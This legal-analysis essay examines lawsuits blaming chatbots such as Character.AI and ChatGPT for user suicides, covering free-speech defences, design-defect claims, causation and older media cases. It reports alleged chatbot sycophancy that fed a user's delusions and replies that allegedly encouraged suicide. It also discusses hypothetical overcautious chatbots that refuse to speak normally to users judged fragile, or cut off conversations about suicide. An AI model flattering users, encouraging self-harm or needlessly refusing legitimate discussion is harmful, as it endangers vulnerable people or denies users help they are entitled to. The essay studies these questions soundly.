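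Lyons is right about the injury. Conway replies that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of" the design, but that link is too weak, since they were also only possible because the app had power. The claim also depends on what the company could have fixed, however. An age check would have kept a fourteen-year-old out and left the conversations available to adults, whereas the picketers in *Snyder* had nothing to fix except their signs. Lyons thinks a legislature could probably require age checks under the more lenient intermediate test.

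Unlike a legislature, a jury decides in hindsight what the company should have done, with a dead child's conversations in front of it. A judge could reduce that danger by telling jurors exactly which missing feature they may consider, as Kuhl seems to have tried to do. With that instruction, Bergman's argument is sound for these features if he can show that the missing check made a difference.

### Human-like manner, memory and flattery

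The suits against OpenAI depend mainly on how ChatGPT talks, which is also Bergman's main worry. He told Hepburn that imitating human relationships was unnecessary and dangerous, and that a chatbot that only provides information is less harmful.

*Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) notes that Conway treated human mannerisms as an alleged design defect, like the missing age check. Bambauer's account of what Conway got right leaves out the mannerisms, a telling omission because a character's way of speaking is hard to separate from its speech.

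FIRE makes the point by quoting *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025). A mother sued several companies, including Roblox, saying her son had become addicted to video games after he started playing at six. Her lawyers argued that the companies could fix the addictive features without changing any content. Judge April Perry replied that, by the same reasoning, authors could be forbidden to end chapters on cliffhangers, since moving a chapter heading doesn't change the book's content.

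Perry thought "addictive" was mostly another word for engaging, and noted that a complaint supposedly not about content used "addictive" 109 times. In *Section 230 and the First Amendment Curtail An Online Videogame Addiction Lawsuit*, Goldman says her ruling is right and the contrary social media rulings are wrong, but he does not know how it would fare on appeal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Addiction to Speech and Press* (2025) goes further, arguing that worries about psychological addiction cannot justify restrictions on most interface design in games and social media.

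The cliffhanger comparison fits a missing report button poorly, because the button isn't part of a story. It fits much better when a character stammers or says it has missed you. An author chooses a cliffhanger for its effect on the reader, and a developer who trains a character to sound lonely is doing something similar. A court that made the company replace "I missed you" with "Welcome back" would be changing the character's words.

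Still, some of these features are easier for Bergman to challenge than others. Memory is the easiest, because a company can stop storing intimate details, or let users delete them, without ruling out any subject or opinion. A chatbot's claim to be human is also fairly easy to challenge, since it is false and the company can correct it with a notice. Lyons expects courts to judge disclosure rules leniently. Warmth is harder, because adults may want it and a kind reply isn't false.

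A rule against flattery is even harder to apply without judging the content of what a chatbot says. Allan Brooks says that ChatGPT drew him into delusions. Even if the complaint calls sycophancy a design defect, his lawyers can show that ChatGPT should have disagreed with him only by telling the jury what he believed, why it was wrong and what ChatGPT answered.

Bergman's best reply is that developers can measure a chatbot's tendency to flatter across thousands of conversations, whatever the subject, and reduce it in training. OpenAI treated flattery that way in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, for being too agreeable. But when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August, so many users missed its manner that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Some users may therefore be paying for a trait that a family calls a defect.

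A court could apply intermediate scrutiny to this group. Lyons acknowledges some resemblance between Garcia and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court accepted that computer code was speech but upheld limits on code that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the code did. That reasoning fits memory well. But warmth and flattery affect users mostly through the software's words, so calling them design features does not avoid the speech problem.

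### Replies about suicide

When the alleged defect is the reply itself, calling it a design defect does little to avoid the speech problem. A chatbot that gives a suicidal user encouragement or a method resembles the mushroom guide more than the speed filter. Lyons expects strict scrutiny to defeat most laws against self-harm messages too.

A family can still bring a negligence claim that openly concerns words. On her podcast with Volokh, Bambauer pointed out that people have won such cases when one person carelessly told another that no car was coming. She would let some plaintiffs win despite the First Amendment if the state's interest in preventing harm closely fits the facts. *Winter* leaves more room for such a claim than it first appears to, because Putnam was publishing another author's book, while OpenAI has no separate author to blame. But Bergman would have to defend this as an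 argument for liability for speech.

He told Hepburn that he would also like chatbots to switch themselves off when a conversation turns to suicide, as an app locks a user out after several wrong passwords. Unlike a password check, the cut-off would have to respond to what the user is saying, and it would end the conversation, even though it looks like a safety feature.

### What liability might do to a system that will discuss anything

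OpenAI cannot review ChatGPT's replies in advance, the way a publisher can have a lawyer read a book before it goes on sale, because ChatGPT writes them in response to users' questions. A company that fears jury verdicts will therefore tend to restrict whole subjects or groups of users, and the critics think this would make general-purpose chatbots much less useful.

FIRE predicts that developers would reduce output to the "most safe, anodyne, and bland ideas" to avoid upsetting even their most sensitive users. It cites judges who refused on similar grounds to hold broadcasters and record companies liable. In *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), relatives of a murdered Texas state trooper blamed a rap album the killer had been listening to. The judge warned that a duty to police recordings would leave only the blandest music on sale. These cases show that courts take the danger seriously, but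 not how large it is, because the plaintiffs lost and the record companies never had to adapt to liability.

Volokh's prediction concerns individual users. He imagines software that guesses, perhaps quite accurately, that someone is fragile. A search engine then withholds news about a suicide in case reading it leads them to suicide, and a chatbot speaks to them with special caution, refusing when they ask it to speak normally. This is a thought experiment, and Volokh has no evidence that companies would go so far. He allows that the rules might differ for children. Bambauer found a similar scenario disturbing, but she did not rule out changing the law if companies become able to recognise vulnerable users and exploit them.

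*Free Speech Tradeoffs and Roleplaying Chatbots* (Calvert, 2025) weighs the more than 20 million people who were using Character.AI each month against the few it had allegedly harmed. Calvert was writing about a Texas case, *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, in which two minors and their mothers asked the court to take the whole platform offline until the company had fixed its defects. The argument is strong against that demand but weaker against a claim for damages, which leaves the app running and lets the company choose its own remedy. The comparison also includes everyone who might lose something, but the only people it counts as harmed are those who have sued.

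The economic warning comes from industry. NetChoice says that Conway's order could deter investment, impede technological breakthroughs and stifle a growing industry, but the summary of its brief with Chamber of Progress gives no figures or examples. In a companion brief supporting Google, the two groups argue that if Google can be liable for supplying cloud computing to Character Technologies, then firms that provide payments or messaging to other apps could face the same risk and become more cautious about whom they serve. That prediction is plausible but not backed by data.

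Both groups have an interest in the outcome. NetChoice's members include Google, Meta and Snap, according to MediaPost's *ACLU, Others Urge Court To Preserve Block On Georgia Parental Consent*, and Google was a defendant in Garcia. Chamber of Progress also has corporate partners. Their funding is a reason to ask for numbers, but it does not refute the argument.

The best support for the critics comes from the social media litigation. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Bansal that companies are settling "even cases they might win" because they fear an enormous verdict. If he is right, a company may also give up lawful features it could have defended in court.

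### What the companies have changed

Bergman's side replies that liability is supposed to change products. A company that must pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, and he told Hepburn that every other American company already owes a duty of reasonable care. Some critics accept part of this. EFF says the law can regulate chatbots and address the harm they do, if the rules are tailored to it. Calvert says companies should assess the risks thoroughly before releasing a chatbot and not wait for a tragedy before adding protections.

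However, a company may be liable for heavy damages over one death after a conversation about suicide, and it receives nothing if a similar conversation helps someone else. It can reasonably conclude that avoiding the subject is cheapest.

Both sides can cite Character.AI's record. In October 2024, the month Garcia sued, the company announced changes to make minors less likely to encounter suggestive material, and a notice directing users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain phrases. By December it had separate models for teenagers and adults. Calvert praised that arrangement because it protected minors without taking lawful speech away from adults.

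In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under eighteen. It did so by 25 November, though they could still make stories and videos with its characters. Bergman told Hepburn that the company had taken "very significant" steps, but that "it took a lawsuit to get them there". On his account, the company could have protected children all along but did so only when failing to protect them became expensive.

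Pressure also came from government. Regulators were asking questions, and the day before the announcement, senators had introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to restrict minors' use of companion chatbots. The order of events suggests that the lawsuits helped, but it doesn't show that they were decisive.

On FIRE's reasoning, the same change looks like the chilling effect the group had predicted five months earlier. No court had found Character.AI defective, and the company withdrew harmless conversations from teenagers along with dangerous ones. But adults kept open-ended chat, so the effect was much narrower than limiting the chatbot to the blandest ideas for everyone. Which reading is better depends on whether the teenagers went back to their friends or moved to an app with fewer protections, and on how many of them had benefited from the conversations they lost. A drop in teenage use would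 not answer either question.

General-purpose assistants have changed less drastically. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. In spring 2026 Hepburn, a journalist, tried several chatbots with messages suggesting suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offered crisis resources and let the conversation continue, while Character.AI ended it, apparently in response to keywords. The tests were informal, but they count against the prediction that every company would respond to lawsuits by making its chatbot refuse to talk.

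When Hepburn said that chatbots struggle to distinguish real distress from frustration, Bergman replied, "If you can't get it right, don't do it at all." That standard goes well beyond age checks and reporting tools. It would require a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT to stop discussing suicide with anyone until it could reliably tell who was in danger, which is very close to what Volokh fears.

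## Can a suicide be traced to a chatbot, and should its maker have foreseen it?

A family that gets past the speech defence and the product question still has to connect the company's conduct to the death. Critics often say that nobody can blame a suicide on a chatbot. In tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that objection can mean that the chatbot made no difference, that the death was too remote from anything the company did, or that the company owed the person no duty of care.

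Whether the chatbot made a difference is a question of factual cause, meaning something without which the harm would not have happened. A death usually has many such causes, so the family does not have to show that the chatbot was the only one. A jury asks whether the person would have lived if the company had taken the precaution it neglected, such as an age check, not whether he would have lived if chatbots did not exist. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, notes that courts in California, where the OpenAI suits are pending, ask whether the defendant was a "substantial factor" in the harm. According to Hepburn, the Los Angeles jury found that the plaintiff's social media addiction was a substantial factor in her depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia.

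Proximate cause is a factual cause close and foreseeable enough for the law to attach liability to it. Florida's courts use foreseeability differently for proximate cause and for the duty of care. A duty arises if the defendant's conduct foreseeably created a general risk to others, while proximate cause depends on whether this particular injury was a foreseeable result. A judge can therefore find a duty, as Conway did in Garcia, and a jury can still decide that the death was too remote.

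Bambauer's *Negligent AI Speech* concentrates on duty because a judge who finds no duty will end the case early, even if the family could prove carelessness and causation. Bambauer concludes that the existing rules could be too broad for AI, too narrow, or both, depending on which analogies the courts choose.

### Deaths that would have happened anyway

Barthold wants AI companies to take the suicide cases extremely seriously. But he points out that so many people use chatbots that some will, just by coincidence, die by suicide soon after using one.

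Suppose, purely for illustration, that a chatbot has 50 million users and their suicide rate is 14 per 100,000 a year. Then 7,000 users would die by suicide each year, or about 135 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. If all users opened the app daily, all 135 would have used it within a day or so of dying.

The true baseline could be lower or higher. Suicide is rarer among young teenagers than among adults, so the baseline would be lower for an app whose users were mostly fourteen. It would be higher if unhappy people were more likely to use chatbots. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* gives a reason to expect that, since people in distress look for connection and answers.

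Collections of cases are therefore weak evidence. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026), Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law, estimates that around 250 people have contacted her organisation since May 2024 about harms they attribute to chatbots, from lost sleep to suicide. That shows many people blame chatbots, but it doesn't show that more people are dying than would have without them.

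If the imaginary chatbot raised its users' suicide rate by one percent, it would cause 70 deaths a year, which would be very hard to spot among 7,000. A one percent reduction would leave 70 people alive, but nobody would know who they were. Barthold's argument shows that timing alone can't establish that a chatbot caused a suicide, but it doesn't address evidence from a particular person's messages and changed behaviour, which Bergman's firm relies on.

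Techdirt's *Human Problems*, by Jess Miers and three other law academics, acknowledges an association between excessive technology use and suicidal thoughts among young people, but says research has not established a direct causal link. *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, by Miers and Yeh, cites more encouraging results. In a study of more than 1,000 users of the chatbot Replika, 30 people said it had helped them avoid suicide. In another study, 13 percent of participants, who were aged 12 to 21, had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92 percent of those users called the advice helpful.

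Both results rest on what users said about themselves, and neither compares those users with similar people who did not use a chatbot. Anyone who died after using Replika could not have answered the questions. Jain's 250 reports are biased the other way, since few people contact a lawyer to say a chatbot helped them.

### One person's messages and behaviour

Garcia's evidence went beyond timing. In a podcast with Volokh, recorded two weeks before Conway's order, Bambauer said the complaint had "quite effectively" described Setzer's behaviour before and after he began using the app. She thought Garcia might have a good argument on factual cause. Setzer's family had sought help for him, but Garcia says she learned of his relationship with the chatbot only after he died, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

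Miers and her three co-authors answer in Techdirt that suicide has no single cause. They list other signs of risk in Garcia's complaint and in press reports, including anxiety, depression, withdrawal, lost sleep and access to lethal means at home. Some of these are poor rival explanations, because Garcia blames the app for them. Lost sleep, for example, is an alternative explanation only if the chatbot wasn't keeping her son awake. But a before-and-after comparison of one boy is also inconclusive. He may have turned to the app because he was already growing depressed, and the timeline would look much the same.

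The messages are also mixed evidence. Bloomberg Government reported that a character allegedly asked Setzer whether "he had a plan" for suicide. Bambauer noted that the chatbot had also told Setzer not to do it, and that the filings left it unclear who had raised the subject first. Because the case settled, no jury read the whole record.

In Raine, which is not one of Bergman's cases, OpenAI said that a full reading of the chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused Adam Raine's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

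That history is evidence for OpenAI, but it isn't decisive. A chatbot could still have made the difference for someone who had survived suicidal thoughts for years. Bergman told Hepburn that his firm had seen many cases in which "active encouragement" overcame a person's instinct for self-preservation. In Shamblin, one of his firm's suits, the complaint alleges that Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT it was time to end his life and received a farewell saying he "did good", according to Ayanian. A message like that is much better evidence than the date someone downloaded an app, though a jury would still have to decide whether a different reply would have saved him.

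### When a suicide breaks the chain

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice and therefore a new cause, which ended the liability of anyone whose earlier carelessness had contributed. *Watters v. TSR, Inc.* (Nelson, 1990), in which a federal appeals court rejected a suit over the game Dungeons & Dragons, set out the main exceptions. A jailer or other custodian may be liable for failing to protect someone he knows to be suicidal. Earlier carelessness may also still count as a legal cause if the person was delirious or insane and could not understand the act or resist the impulse.

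Chatbot cases fit these exceptions poorly. Garcia's lawyers conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of Setzer. They did allege that he was too young to understand that the character was not real, but that is different from being unable to understand what suicide is.

Bergman has a better chance in courts that look mainly at foreseeability. In *Cotten v. Wilson*, the Tennessee Supreme Court held that a woman's suicide broke the chain of causation because the evidence could not show it was reasonably foreseeable (Kirby, 2019). The defendant won, but under this reasoning a family might establish causation if it can show that the suicide was reasonably foreseeable.

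Miers and her three co-authors think most claims against chatbot companies will fail on proximate cause. They accept that a chatbot might sometimes be a factual cause of a suicide, but they consider the link too weak when so many other things contribute and the tool is a general one. That seems right for a feed that someone scrolled for years, but it is less convincing for a chatbot's reply to a person who has just said he wants to die.

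In Garcia, the defendants also disputed causation in the failure-to-warn claim. They said Garcia had not alleged that she monitored her son's technology, used parental controls or routinely read the warnings that come with software. The objection has some force, because in Florida a buyer who never read the label cannot win a claim over what it left out. In her order for the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Conway replied that she knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings. Garcia had alleged that a warning would have led her to seek additional help for her son, which is plausible, since she had already found him a therapist.

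### Songs, games and television

In its motion to dismiss, Character Technologies relied on older suits that blamed media companies for suicides and killings, according to AEI. FIRE says Conway's order conflicts with those precedents. The media companies won those suits, but not always on free speech grounds.

The best known case concerns Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution". John McCollum, who was nineteen and had serious emotional problems, died while listening to Osbourne's records, and his parents sued the singer and his record company. In *McCollum v. CBS, Inc* (Croskey, 1988), a California appeals court held that the First Amendment barred the suit because Osbourne had not intended to bring about an imminent suicide and his music was not likely to do so. The court added that the suit would have failed anyway, since the defendants had no duty to prevent a death they could not reasonably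 have foreseen. According to Open Casebook's *Willer v. Osbourne*, another court rejected a second suit over the same song on First Amendment grounds.

In an earlier California appeal, *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co* (Christian, 1981), the court rejected a suit on behalf of a nine-year-old girl whose attackers had allegedly copied a scene from a television film. According to Nelson's later summary, the First Amendment protected the broadcaster because it had not incited the crime, even though it allegedly knew of studies showing that susceptible viewers might imitate violence.

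The Dungeons & Dragons case came out differently. Sheila Watters said the game had taken over her son Johnny's mind and driven him to suicide. The trial judge relied on the First Amendment, but Nelson deliberately avoided it and decided the appeal on ordinary tort law. He held that the maker breached no duty by selling the game without checking each player's mental state, and that the suicide broke the chain of causation. He also doubted that the game caused the death in fact, since nobody could know whether Johnny would have lived if he had never played.

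In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), Judge Hoeveler dismissed the suit on grounds of duty, proximate cause and the First Amendment. Ronny Zamora, a teenager who had killed his 83-year-old neighbour, and his parents blamed three networks for showing him ten years of violent television. They did not identify any programme that had incited him, and they declined a chance to amend the complaint. Bergman's suits, by contrast, point to particular messages, so *Zamora* is the weakest of the four precedents against him.

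The two California rulings matter most for the suits against OpenAI because published decisions of the state's Court of Appeal bind trial judges there. *Olivia N.* is especially difficult for Bergman because, if a court treats chatbot output like a television film, OpenAI's general knowledge that some users are susceptible will not be enough to make it liable.

His best answer is *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California Supreme Court case that Croskey had to distinguish. A radio station broadcast a disc jockey's movements and offered a prize to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers speeding after him caused a crash that killed another motorist. The court held the station liable and said the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury merely because someone inflicts it with words.

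### A conversation with one listener

Croskey distinguished the radio contest partly because Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier. "There was no dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners," he wrote. A chatbot does interact with its user as they talk. Damages over one death could make a song unavailable to everyone else, since its words are the same for every listener, whereas a chatbot company can change what its system tells users who mention suicide without changing other conversations.

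Nelson's reasoning is also harder to apply. He asked how a game company could have foreseen a suicide that the boy's mother had not. Garcia did not foresee her son's death either, but the chatbot company had his conversations on its computers, and she had never seen them.

In his podcast conversation with Bambauer, Volokh said that when one person talks to another, the law could perhaps hold a speaker liable for ignoring warning signs, while leaving people free to write songs or to discuss suicide in ordinary conversation. Bambauer imagined talking with a teenager who had become obsessed with her and whose mental health was visibly worsening. She wondered whether she might breach a duty of ordinary care by asking him about suicide.

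Volokh doubted that this helps a case against a chatbot. A chatbot tailors its replies, he said, but it is still a program for speaking to a large number of people. He also thought it could not distinguish a user who was really suicidal from one who was playing along or had said something ambiguous. In his last exchange, for example, Setzer asked a chatbot playing a fictional queen what she would say if he came home, which reads like part of the story to anyone who does not know that he had talked about suicide before.

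Bambauer replied that stored data blurs the line between a broadcast and a private conversation. A record company knew nothing about the people who bought an album, but an internet company that makes its users log in has a long history of what each has said and done, and might be able to predict who is likely to come to harm. It may therefore be what lawyers call the least cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Garcia (2025) put it more bluntly in Senate testimony, saying that chatbots' memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

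Even so, Bambauer doubted that Character Technologies could have foreseen Setzer's death. The company could plausibly say that it had trained its chatbots with safeguards and that they did more good than harm overall. In her view, Garcia would have to show that the company should have expected deaths among users like Setzer that would not otherwise have happened. Conway required only a general risk to find a duty, so Bambauer's test is stricter and closer to proximate cause. The argument from overall benefit is weaker, because a medicine that saves thousands of people can still have a defect that its maker should have fixed.

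### Warning signs and what the companies did about them

Predicting a suicide is different from responding to what a user has written. Techdirt describes a woman who decided on suicide so suddenly that she would truthfully have told her psychiatrist, at their last session, that she was not considering it. A chatbot company can hardly predict a suicide better than a psychiatrist can when the user gives no sign of considering it.

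But many users do give signs. Raine did, by OpenAI's own account. Garcia reportedly alleged in her complaint that Character.AI's system halted some of Setzer's earlier exchanges about suicide. Miers and Yeh cite a UCLA study in which LLMs detected forms of distress that existing methods often miss, though Hepburn found that chatbots still had trouble with indirect remarks. Volokh's doubt about feasibility therefore looks too strong for explicit statements, but it remains reasonable for role play.

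The referrals in Raine help OpenAI show that it took precautions, but they also suggest that it had foreseen conversations of this kind. That weakens another defence, reported in LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen’s death*, that the death involved "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. Talking about despair is an obvious use for a system that will discuss almost anything. OpenAI would do better to argue that a particular user deliberately evaded a safeguard, if there is evidence of that in the logs.

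Bergman's side says the companies knew of the danger well before anyone died. Garcia alleged in her complaint that her son's suicide was the "predictable result" of months of manipulation, according to Tech Justice Law Project. Conway found the complaint "replete with allegations" that the defendants knew the risks. Bergman told Hepburn that Google researchers had warned about human-like chatbots in 2020 and lost their jobs after doing so. Such warnings can support a duty, which requires only a general risk, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could have foreseen a particular death.

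Knowledge about a particular user would be stronger evidence. Garcia alleged that her son had identified himself as a minor, and the company had the messages in which he discussed suicide. But it is unclear whether the law will treat a company as knowing something that its computers recorded but no employee read.

Bergman must also identify an intervention that would have worked. He told Hepburn that continuing a conversation keeps a suicidal person isolated even if some of the replies are supportive, so he wants the chatbot to switch itself off. But if the system did halt some of Setzer's conversations about suicide, that did not prevent his death. An alert to his parents might have done more, since they were already looking for help and did not know about the character.

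Nelson thought the only practical way to keep a game from every fragile player was to stop selling it, and he was confident that no Kentucky court would let a jury require that. Bergman, who says "don't do it at all," accepts a similar result for conversations about suicide. Volokh objects that foreseeing a harm is not enough to make someone liable for it. A newspaper that reports on a man accused of abusing children may foresee that a reader will attack him, but it is not liable for the attack. The company's conduct must also have been unreasonable, and a court has to consider the useful speech that liability would discourage.

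Miers and Yeh add that liability could make detection worse, because a company has less reason to study suicidal users if its findings may later count against it. Negligence law partly reduces this problem, since a company can also be liable for risks it didn't know about but should have. Miers and Yeh suggest that legislators consider a liability shield like Section 230 to encourage investment in safer responses. But unless the shield had conditions, it would also protect a company that ignored warning signs.
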